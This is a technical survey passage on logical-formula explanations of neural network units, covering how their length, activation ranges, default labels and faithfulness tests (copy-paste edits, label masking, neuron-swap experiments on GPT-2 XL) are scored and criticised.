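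Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, enlarged the set of concepts instead. They linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and gave each general concept a mask that combines the masks of the concepts below it. "Animal" covers every pixel marked "cat" or "dog", for example, though nobody had labeled those pixels "animal". This turned 672 labels into 1,177 concepts. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a unit by IoU had been added from WordNet, even at low thresholds.

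"Animal" is much easier to read than a long list of animals joined by OR, and it gives the same mask. This substitution works only if the concepts share a place in the hierarchy, which cradles, buses and fire escapes do not, even though they all have vertical rails.

Massidda and Bacciu also ranked concepts by precision, which they call recall, because a unit that responds to several things can match each of them only partly. For unit 196 in ResNet-18, the best concept by IoU was "house" (0.098), compared with 0.035 for "shelter". The best by precision were "bandstand" (0.631) and "pavilion" (0.568). These narrower concepts activate the unit reliably, but each may account for very little of its activity.

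Both extensions make formula length a worse guide to how hard a formula is to read. Harth does not count EXPAND towards the length, and "animal" counts as one concept no matter how many labels are beneath it. Harth also warns that a formula with ten concepts may be less useful than one with three, even if the longer formula has a higher IoU.

### How many concepts people can use

By 2023 formulas usually had three concepts, and La Rosa and colleagues adopted that length as common practice. Makinwa and colleagues had earlier chosen three, citing Mu and Andreas, who used ten for most of their image analysis and shortened the formulas to three in several figures for clarity. None of these papers reports an experiment showing that three is the best length.

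A limit of three concepts is still a reasonable compromise. Based on the averages for ResNet-18, three concepts probably give more than half of the IoU gain that ten would. For the sports-field unit, adding the second and third concepts raised the IoU by 0.07, and adding the next seven raised it by 0.05. Each further concept also requires another round of search.

The best evidence on how many concepts people can handle comes from a study of a different kind of explanation, the weighted sum of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed such sums to 125 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A bed in the picture might add 4.2 points to "bedroom" and a coffee table might subtract 1.5, and the class with the most points is the explanation's prediction. Participants marked which concepts they saw in each of ten images, then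 guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the network's class scored highest when Ramaswamy and colleagues added up the concepts that participants had marked. They used only images for which the correct concepts lead to the network's answer, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. More than a third of the predictions were wrong because participants misjudged what was in the picture. The standard deviations across participants were 22 to 30 points, so the small advantage over example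 images means little.

People also spent less time on each concept when there were more, about 2.2 seconds with eight and 1.4 with 32, so some of the drop in recognition may come from haste or boredom. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32.

That limit probably doesn't carry over to logical formulas. In a plain list of concepts joined by OR, a reader who spots one can stop looking, so ten concepts may be manageable. A nested formula with several exclusions can require a judgement on every term, so even five may be too many. Still, readers in the study made mistakes even with eight concepts, which is fewer than Mu and Andreas used for most of their image units.

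### Putting a price on length

A search could subtract a fixed penalty λ for each concept instead of setting a maximum length, and so maximise IoU − λ × length. Adding a concept then improves the score only if it raises the IoU by more than λ. For the sports-field unit, whose IoU is 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17 with one, three and ten concepts, a λ of 0.01 gives scores of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.07, so the three-concept formula scores highest. With a λ of 0.005, the scores are 0.045, 0.105 and 0.12, so the ten-concept formula scores highest. The penalty makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose λ.

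Ramaswamy and colleagues used a related method, an L1 penalty, for their weighted sums. The penalty grows with the size of each weight and pushes unimportant weights to zero. Their example explanation of "bedroom" still combined 37 concepts.

Description length seems a less arbitrary way to penalize long formulas, because it measures an explanation and its errors in the same unit, bits. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to breaking whole networks into understandable parts. It adds the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. The paper doesn't score formulas for individual units, but the calculation is easy to try on one.

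Choosing one of 1,105 concepts takes about 10 bits and choosing one of three operators about 1.6, so each added concept lengthens the formula by roughly 12 bits. On a 7 × 7 grid, ADE20k's 22,210 images have about 1.1 million cells, so naming one takes about 20 bits. If the corrections list every cell that the formula gets wrong, adding an OR term shortens the formula and corrections combined only if it fixes more cells than it gets newly wrong. The unit must then be active on more than half of the added cells, whereas 6% might be enough to raise IoU. Average precision is far below a half, so for a typical unit the shortest explanation would have no formula.

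Encoding the corrections differently gives nearly the opposite answer. If the code includes the rates at which the unit fires where the formula is true and where it is false, even a modest difference between those rates saves many bits over a million cells. The twelve bits added by each concept are then negligible, and formulas could become very long. Using description length therefore still requires a judgement about which errors matter.

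Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a level the user chooses, instead of simply minimising the total. For the sports-field unit, a minimum IoU of 0.10 would need at most three concepts, and a minimum of 0.20 would rule out even the ten-concept formula. They also point out that complexity depends on the reader. "Sports fields, except football fields" is shorter for a person than the ten-concept formula, but a program limited to Broden's labels can't express it.

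### Scores on data the search has not seen

Longer formulas have more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the probing dataset. With ten formulas in the beam, 1,105 concepts and three operators, the search compares about 33,000 candidates at each step, and many scene concepts have only a few dozen images. Testing the finished formula on new images would show how much of its score is due to chance.

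Mu and Andreas, Makinwa and colleagues, and La Rosa and colleagues all scored their formulas on the same data they had used to search for them. Makinwa and colleagues also computed detection accuracy, a different score, on the same images. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Mu and Andreas's paper asked for a test on held-out data.

Related work did separate fitting from scoring. Massidda and Bacciu fitted weighted combinations of units to concepts on four fifths of their sample and scored them on the rest, but did not do this for single-unit labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset to test their explanations. They also ran a check that is closer to unit formulas. They labelled 123 units once with ADE20k and once with another part of Broden, and 60 units got very different labels. This is a harder test than using new images from the same collection, because the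 mix of scenes and objects also changes.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues observe in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) that few automated methods first propose an interpretation and then verify it. Their method proposes labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes and verifies them in a separate step.

Overfitting is most likely in the sentence network. Its concepts include 2,000 words, and the rarer ones presumably occur in only a few of the 10,000 sentence pairs. If a word occurs in just one pair that the formula doesn't yet cover, and the unit happens to fire on that pair, then i = 1 and e = 0, so adding the word with OR is certain to raise the IoU. This may partly explain why the scores keep rising past 30 concepts. Mu and Andreas could have checked this on other pairs, since they searched only 10,000 of SNLI's 570,000.

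## Explaining weak and middling activations as well as the strongest, 2023

The image formulas described so far cover only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, so La Rosa and colleagues considered them incomplete. Their 2023 method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a unit's activations into five ranges and finds a separate formula for each.

### What the top 0.5% leaves out

The objection matters little unless weaker activations affect the network's predictions. To test this, La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer they studied and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking the strongest of their five ranges changed 13.8%, the weakest 9.7%, and the three in between 11.6–12.9% each. They conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions.

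That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one. The weakest range probably contains far more activations than the top 0.5%, yet removing it changed fewer predictions. The strongest range generally includes the top 0.5%, and masking the rest of that range as well added less than one percentage point. Masking equally many activations at random would be a helpful comparison.

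La Rosa and colleagues also varied the threshold for 100 units, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, and did the same starting from the lowest activations. As the range widened, the formulas contained more colours and fewer objects. The mix also differed between equally sized ranges of strong and weak activations. The researchers attribute both results to units recognising different concepts at different activation levels.

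The first result could be an effect of mask size. A wider range gives the unit a larger mask, and IoU tends to be higher for concepts whose area is close to the mask's. La Rosa and colleagues reject this explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas but respond in opposite ways to the threshold. However, IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and colours occur in far more images than objects do, so size could still account for much of the shift towards colours. The difference between strong and weak ranges of equal size is better evidence for their view.

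### Five ranges, five formulas

For one unit, the method goes as follows.

1. Record the unit's activations over the probing dataset and discard the zeros.
2. Sort the remaining values into five clusters with K-means. This standard algorithm starts with five centres, assigns each value to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. Take the smallest and largest value in each cluster as the lower and upper limits of an activation range.
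4. For each range, mark the pixels whose activation lies between the limits, and search for the formula of at most three concepts with the highest IoU.

Since the activations are single numbers, the clusters are intervals that don't overlap. If two neighbouring centres are 1.0 and 2.0, the border between their ranges is at 1.5. La Rosa and colleagues also devised a faster search, called MMESH, which made it practical to run five searches per unit.

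Because a middle range has an upper limit, a pixel inside the formula's area lowers precision if the unit fires there either too weakly or too strongly. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, with its activations on dogs spread evenly over the five ranges. The label "dog" is then a good one for the unit as a whole, but its precision is only 0.2 in each range. For any formula, the precisions in the five ranges add up to at most 1, because each pixel belongs to at most one range.

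The method also leaves out the positions where the unit outputs exactly zero, so even five good formulas for its different firing strengths would not describe when it is inactive.

La Rosa and colleagues report two image-level scores alongside IoU, recall and precision. Both use the number of images in which the unit's mask and the formula's mask share at least one pixel.

- Sample coverage, which Makinwa and colleagues called detection accuracy, divides this number by the number of images that contain the formula's mask anywhere. It is precision at the level of images.
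- Explanation coverage divides it by the number of images in which the unit is active in the given range. It is recall at the level of images.

Suppose a formula holds somewhere in 500 images, the unit's activation falls within the range somewhere in 400, and the two masks overlap in 300. Sample coverage is 300/500 = 60% and explanation coverage is 300/400 = 75%. A single shared pixel is enough for an image to count as an overlap, so both scores tend to be high when the masks are large.

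### The scores for each range

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and used ADE20k as the probing dataset. The first two rows use only the top 0.5% of activations.

| Explanation | IoU | Recall | Precision | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept (2017 method) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
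| Three concepts (2020 method) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Average of the five ranges | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The average IoU of 0.15 is nearly twice the 2020 method's 0.08, but the two weakest activation ranges account for most of the difference. The other three ranges average about 0.10. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest ranges raise the average.

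The same decline appears in a later, larger run. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) applied the method to all 512 units of a ResNet-18 layer and got average IoUs of 0.219, 0.132, 0.102, 0.083 and 0.070 from the weakest activation range to the strongest.

Range 5 is the fairest comparison with the 2020 method, because it also covers the strongest activations, though with a less extreme cut-off. Its formulas explain this wider band with the same average precision and a higher recall, 0.22 against 0.15, but they still miss 78% of the activity in the range.

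A high IoU in the weakest range is much less impressive than it looks, because a large mask overlaps a large formula by chance. Let p be the share of all pixels where the unit is active in the range, and q the share that the formula covers. If the two have nothing to do with each other, they share pq of the pixels. Recall is then q, precision is p, and IoU is

pq / (p + q − pq).

If the unit's activation falls within the range on a third of the pixels and the formula covers half of them, the IoU is 0.25 by chance. For the top 0.5% of activations, the same formula would get only about 0.005 by chance. An IoU of 0.08 for these top activations is therefore evidence of a real match, whereas 0.27 in the weakest range may be barely better than chance.

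The coverage scores have the same problem. If the unit fires weakly in almost every image, and almost every image contains some part of the formula, the masks will nearly always overlap somewhere. This is enough to account for an explanation coverage of 0.99.

### Default labels

The formulas confirm the suspicion. In the weakest activation ranges, they were often unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours mixed with a very common concept, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few formulas also recurred across many units, which would be surprising if different units had learned to detect different things.

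La Rosa and colleagues therefore ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are still random, and every range got a formula of this kind. They call these formulas default labels, because the search falls back on them when activations match no particular concept. They call a range with a default label unspecialised.

The formula for chance overlap explains why the search would return them. For unrelated masks, IoU rises with q, so the best formula is the one with the largest mask. In ADE20k, that means joining very common colours with OR. A scene label covers whole images but is absent from most images. La Rosa's 2024 thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, reports that searching for the highest recall instead of the highest IoU also converges on colours.

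An untrained network is a good control, but its activations are not pure noise. Random filters still react to brightness and colour, so some of the colour formulas may describe a real, though useless, response. A default label also doesn't prove that a range carries no information. The activations could match a concept that nobody annotated, and masking the weakest range did change 9.7% of predictions. La Rosa and colleagues also allow that the unit may have learned to ignore whatever the formula covers.

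Where the default labels fall depends on whether the layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ResNet-18's layer ends in one, so the activations nearest zero are in range 1. The DenseNet-161 layer that La Rosa and colleagues examined doesn't, so its lowest ranges contain negative values and the activations nearest zero are in the middle ranges. They checked 128 random units in each network.

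| Range | ResNet-18 (ReLU): IoU | Unspecialised | DenseNet-161 (no ReLU): IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

(The text of the 2023 paper says that ResNet-18's second range is unspecialised "half of the time", but its table gives 37%.)

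In both networks, the ranges with the most default labels have the highest IoU. Ranking the networks by average IoU over the five ranges would put DenseNet (0.20) above ResNet-18 (0.15), even though more of DenseNet's formulas are uninformative default labels (about 39%, compared with 26% for ResNet-18).

A few ranges are only partly specialised, meaning that their formulas start with a default label and end with a different concept. They make up at most 3% of any range in ResNet-18, but in DenseNet they make up 12% of range 2 and 17% of range 4, which lie on either side of the range nearest zero. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that the clustering causes this, since a misplaced border would mix specialised activations with unspecialised ones.

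### From surroundings to objects

Apart from the default labels, the formulas in ReLU layers tend to become more specific as activations get stronger, from general concepts such as buildings and sky in the lower ranges to particular objects in the higher ones. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation. For example, the formulas for unit 455 in ResNet-18 describe streets in increasingly specific contexts.

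The pattern is also spatial, since within a picture the weaker activations often cover what surrounds the object that triggers the strongest ones. This could be useful to the network, because a unit that fires strongly at a car and moderately at the road around it would carry information about both.

But the surroundings could also show up for less interesting reasons. Enlarging the activation map fills the space between strongly active and inactive positions with intermediate values that the unit never produced, and this space is where the object's surroundings are. Neighbouring positions also take input from overlapping parts of the picture, so the position next to a car may activate moderately because its input includes part of the car.

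Mask size probably contributes too. K-means puts a unit's many small activations into broad masks and its few large ones into narrow masks, and broad masks favour broad concepts. La Rosa and colleagues report progressive specialisation as an observation and give examples, but they don't count how many units follow the pattern. Repeating the analysis with only the original 7 × 7 positions, and comparing ranges whose masks are the same size, would show how much of the pattern remains.

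### Units with several unrelated concepts

Some units respond to different things at different activation strengths. The formulas for unit 368 involve a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different activation ranges. A method that explained only the strongest activations would miss most of this and might make the unit look specialised.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas for all five ranges. They judged about 85% of the units to be polysemantic. The other 15%, or roughly 19 units, responded to related concepts in every range, and they call these units highly specialised. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the strongest activations, had judged 31% of units to be polysemantic.

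The comparison exaggerates how messy units are, because a unit with several formulas has several chances to fail. A ResNet-18 unit has about 3.7 ranges without a default label. Suppose each range had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, independently of the others. The chance of all of them passing would be 0.69^3.7, or about 25%, so 75% of units would count as polysemantic even without comparing ranges with each other. Ranges of the same unit are surely not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but the stricter test could account for much of the rise.

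It is also unclear which test produced the 15% figure, because the 2023 paper and the thesis both report it but describe the test differently. The paper counts a unit as specialised only if the labels of all its ranges are related. The thesis sets default labels aside and requires each range's label to contain related concepts, without clearly requiring the ranges to be related to one another. On a literal reading, a unit with "windmill" in one range and "closet" in another could pass the thesis's test but not the paper's.

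These judgements are subjective, and sampling error adds a margin of about six percentage points either way to the 15%. Most units probably do respond to more than one kind of thing over their full range of activations, but the exact share depends heavily on how strictly one interprets "related".

### Choosing the ranges

La Rosa and colleagues chose clustering so that each range would group activations with a shared meaning, such as all the activations for cars. Cutting at fixed percentiles could split these between two ranges, so "car" might appear twice, or another concept might score higher in both.

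K-means doesn't really solve this problem, because it uses only the size of each activation, not what is in the picture. If a unit's response to cars runs from 2 to 4 and K-means puts a border at 3, the split is just as bad as one made by a percentile. La Rosa and colleagues chose K-means because, according to the thesis, it was the only feasible option among publicly available algorithms, as more sophisticated ones needed too much time or memory. They acknowledge that the formulas depend closely on the ranges and suggest developing a clustering algorithm for this purpose.

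They settled on five ranges after trying larger numbers on 50 units.

| Ranges | IoU | Recall | Precision | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The falling scores are weak evidence for using five ranges. More ranges mean smaller masks, which lowers the overlap expected by chance and divides each concept's precision among more ranges, even if the additional formulas are true. Repetition is a better reason to use five, because with many ranges about 75% of the labels recur in neighbouring ranges. Explaining 15 ranges also takes three times as long as explaining five. Still, if up to 30% of the labels are new, a unit with 15 ranges could gain about four formulas that the five-range version misses. The comparison also starts at five, so it can't show whether two or three ranges would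 do nearly as well.

Beam search also does not always find the best formula for a range. La Rosa and Gilpin later computed guaranteed optimal formulas for the strongest of the five ranges in 50 DenseNet units and found that beam search had missed the best one more than 30% of the time.

Five formulas with three concepts each give the reader up to 15 concepts to follow. Leaving out the default labels reduces this to about 11 for a typical ResNet-18 unit, about as many as in one of Mu and Andreas's longest image formulas. Even 11 is probably a strain, since readers in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues made mistakes with only eight. The reader must also keep track of which formula belongs to which strength of activation.

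Spreading ten concepts over several activation ranges describes much more of what a unit does than using all ten for the top 0.5% of activations. A longer formula for that one range describes the same small set of activations in more detail. Covering several ranges therefore seems a better use of the same effort for someone who wants to know when a unit fires at all.

### Evidence from other networks

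In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied language models by choosing a concept and measuring its activation range, rather than choosing a range and searching for a concept. For each unit, they collected its activations on all the texts with a given label, such as "sports" or "business" in a collection of news stories. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these activations and assigned the concept the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where the user chooses τ.

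The units that responded most strongly to these labels often had fairly distinct activation ranges for different labels, but the ranges of less responsive units overlapped much more. Ranges also overlapped substantially in the first layers of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. In a Llama model, stories about computer chips produced one unit's typical activation for science and technology. Stories near the upper end of the unit's science-and-technology range mixed technology with business, and some near the lower end involved sport or world news.

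Haider and colleagues suppressed a concept by altering the unit only within that concept's activation range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the whole unit. We would expect part of this advantage from any method that alters fewer activations. The study also used only a few broad labels, and a range that separates sport from business in news stories may contain many other concepts in ordinary text.

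Middling activations can also reveal a cue that the strongest ones don't. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, the shape's position indicated which shape it was, with squares on the left. The six pictures that most activated the "square" output were all large squares and didn't show that position mattered. Of six pictures with a score near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, the side the network had learned to associate with squares.

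Six pictures are weak evidence, but O'Mahony and colleagues then used the idea for retraining. They took images with scores near zero, removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest with K-means and looked through the groups for signs of a misleading cue. They then retrained only the network's final layer on a balanced selection. They measured success by the network's accuracy on its worst subgroup, such as water birds photographed on land.

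| Task | Worst subgroup, before | After | Average accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Blond hair or not | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

A similar earlier method, which grouped all the images instead of only the middling ones, reached 76.2% and 53.7% on the worst subgroups. This suggests that much of the improvement came from selecting the middling images, although the two methods also retrain the network differently.

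These results apply to output units, where a score near zero means the network does not clearly place the picture inside or outside the class, so one would expect to find misleading cues there. A middling activation in a hidden channel has no such fixed meaning, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

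## Testing explanations by changing the input or the network, 2020–2026

Even a good formula for every activation range would only record which concepts were present when the unit fired. La Rosa and colleagues mention the problem of telling whether a unit recognises planes or only planes in the sky. Pixel-level annotations help because they show whether the unit is active on the plane or on the sky. But a unit's activation at one position depends on a wide area of the image, so a unit that is active only on plane pixels may still need surrounding sky to activate.

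If every plane in the probing dataset is in the sky, "plane" and "plane surrounded by sky" have the same mask, and so the same IoU, recall and precision. The standard operators can't express the difference, because no pixel shows both plane and sky, which leaves the mask of "plane AND sky" empty. More photographs of planes in the sky would not distinguish the two explanations, so the network has to be tested on other images, such as a plane in a hangar or a sky with no plane.

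Nor does overlap show whether the unit has any influence on the network's answer.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

These gaps correspond to two claims about a unit. An explanation is faithful on the input side if it correctly describes which inputs activate the unit. It is faithful on the output side if it correctly describes how the unit's activation changes what the network does.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good description of a unit should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. In one example, a language model unit activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the unit promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither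 observation would reveal alone.

A formula like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes only which inputs activate a unit. An explanation can be wrong about the unit's effect on the output only if it also includes a claim about that effect, for example that the unit makes the network more likely to answer "swimming hole".

### Pasting in what the formula names

Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by editing inputs by hand. The units are in the last hidden layer, so each has one weight per class, which gives its contribution to that class. They looked for units that contributed strongly to a class but had a suspicious formula, then edited an input to match the formula or to stop matching it, and checked whether the prediction changed. They call the edited inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples.

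One unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". A unit that contributes to "swimming hole" detects water that is not blue, and making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". Adding a cradle to a street changed the prediction to "fire escape", and adding washing machines to a forest path changed it to "viaduct".

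Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the prediction usually did not change. The igloo changed the prediction quite reliably, and the cradle did so less reliably.

Mu and Andreas also tried the edited pictures on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes as the ResNet-18 they had probed. Blue water changed the prediction in many of these networks, which they take as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo did not have the same effect across networks, so they consider its effect an artefact of the ResNet-18.

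The igloo example is arguably the better evidence for a formula. Blue water also fooled other networks, so it might well have fooled the ResNet-18 even without that unit. The igloo example relied on a quirk of one network, and the formula had pointed to that quirk.

The sentence network gave similar results. Unit 39, the "nobody" unit, has a positive weight for "contradiction" (0.047) and a negative weight for "entailment" (−0.117). Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly predicted "entailment" for the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network predicted "contradiction". The correct answer is "neutral", because somebody else might be cooking too. Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis had the same effect, as expected from the formula for unit 133.

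Two further sentence examples are weaker because they change the correct answer without changing the words in the formula. In one, the premise is edited to place two people at a pool instead of a station, so the hypothesis that they are inside no longer necessarily follows. The network still predicts "entailment". This is consistent with the behaviour of unit 941, which responds to "inside" in the hypothesis and favours entailment, but it is also consistent with any network that makes little use of the premise.

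A successful edit is evidence that the added concept activates the unit and that the unit changes the prediction. It doesn't establish either claim separately, because pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many units. Measuring the unit's activation before and after the edit would test the first claim, and repeating the edit with the unit switched off would test the second. A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the formula may be wrong, the pasted object may look too unnatural, or other units may outweigh this one.

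Mu and Andreas picked their cases by hand and report no success rate, so their examples show that a formula can lead someone to a mistake in the network, but not how often. Still, this is one of the few tests of formulas with several concepts (three for images and five for sentences). Most edits tested only one concept from the formula, with the exception of the blue water edit, which tested an exclusion.

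### Hiding everything except the formula's region

La Rosa and colleagues introduced label masking in 2023. It tests explanations by changing only the input, and works as follows for one unit, one activation range and one formula.

1. Run an image through the network and keep the unit's activations at the positions where they fall within the range.
2. Hide everything in the image outside the formula's mask, run it again, and record the activations at the same positions.
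3. Compare the two lists of activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they have no positions of activity in common.
4. Average the result over all images in which the unit is active in that range.

If a unit really detects planes, hiding the sky should make little difference, and the score should be near 1. La Rosa and colleagues report these averages. The first two columns of scores use only the top 0.5% of activations.

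| Network | One concept | Three concepts | Range 1 (lowest) | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
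| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Three-concept formulas score lower than single concepts in four of the five networks, although their IoU is higher. The masking could explain this without any fault in the longer formulas. Most of the single-concept labels in ResNet-18 are scenes, and masking an image with its own scene label hides nothing, so the score is automatically 1. Unions of colours also leave much of a picture visible. This may be why the weakest range in ResNet-18, which has many default labels, scores higher than the two strongest ranges.

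Cosine similarity also ignores how strong the activations are, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a unit's activations at three positions are 3, 4 and 5, and masking reduces all of them to 0.1. The unit has lost more than 97% of its total response, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98. Activations within one range are similar by construction, so almost any faint but uniform response to the masked image will get a high score.

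The published averages suggest that the score can stay above a half even when the masked image no longer contains what the unit was responding to. In ResNet-18, the average single concept overlaps the unit's activity in only 14% of the images where the unit is active. In the rest, the masking hides every position where the unit was active. Even if the 14% all had a perfect score, the rest would need to average about 0.56 to give the reported 0.62, assuming that La Rosa and colleagues averaged over all these images, as their definition requires.

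La Rosa and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the strength of the activations. They found that it was hard to compare between units and that its averages were similar for different explanation methods.

Hiding the context also produces an input unlike any in the training data, because a plane cut out of its photograph has an artificial outline and a large blank area around it. If the activation drops, the unit may depend on the sky, or the blank area may have caused the drop. Pasting the plane onto several ordinary backgrounds would be a better test. If the activation stays at full strength, that is fairly good evidence that the plane alone is enough to activate the unit.

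But label masking doesn't test whether the plane is necessary, which would require hiding the plane and keeping the sky. It also doesn't test exclusions. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the masking hides all the blue water, so it can't show whether blue water would activate the unit. Still, it is the only one of these tests that researchers have run systematically on logical formulas.

### Descriptions of neurons in language models

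Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the input side and the output side of neuron descriptions separately. GPT-4 had written the descriptions in an earlier project, one for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and had scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best descriptions, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

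To test descriptions on the input side, the researchers treated each one as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" becomes "2000", "2001" and so on, and the description claims that the neuron fires on all of these strings and nothing else. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, which show where the neuron fails to fire as described. To find cases where the neuron fires on text that doesn't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether it fit.

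GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the strings they covered did not activate the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence about a class held every Wednesday but not for one about Thursday. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the activating text in the test. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so GPT-4's descriptions contain real information.

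GPT-4's own scores did not predict which descriptions would pass (their correlation with F1 was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain that a bad description can get a high score because GPT-4 computed each score on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

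To test how a neuron affects the output, Huang and colleagues swapped its activations between inputs. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would run this prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

They chose tasks that the model could already do, such as converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. For each task, they swapped a growing share of the neurons in a layer and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons:

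- by GPT-4's score for a description that mentions the concept;
- by how closely the neuron's activation follows the concept in the test inputs;
- at random.

Neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones in most tasks, except those involving numbers, where they did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect in every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of them, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

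That last result is weak evidence about whether any one description is right. If hundreds of neurons jointly represent a year, changing one will rarely change the answer, even if its description is perfect. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because it shows that the layer contained neurons with the right effect and that the descriptions did not identify them. A pass would be strong evidence for a description, since it is hard to get the predicted answer by accident, but a failure is weaker evidence against it because the neuron might matter in some other task.

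Huang and colleagues tested only free-text descriptions. They are more optimistic about structured formalisms such as programming languages, partly because ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. A logical formula avoids much of this vagueness because the annotations determine exactly where it is true. The input-side test should therefore be easier to run on formulas, provided someone annotates the new inputs.

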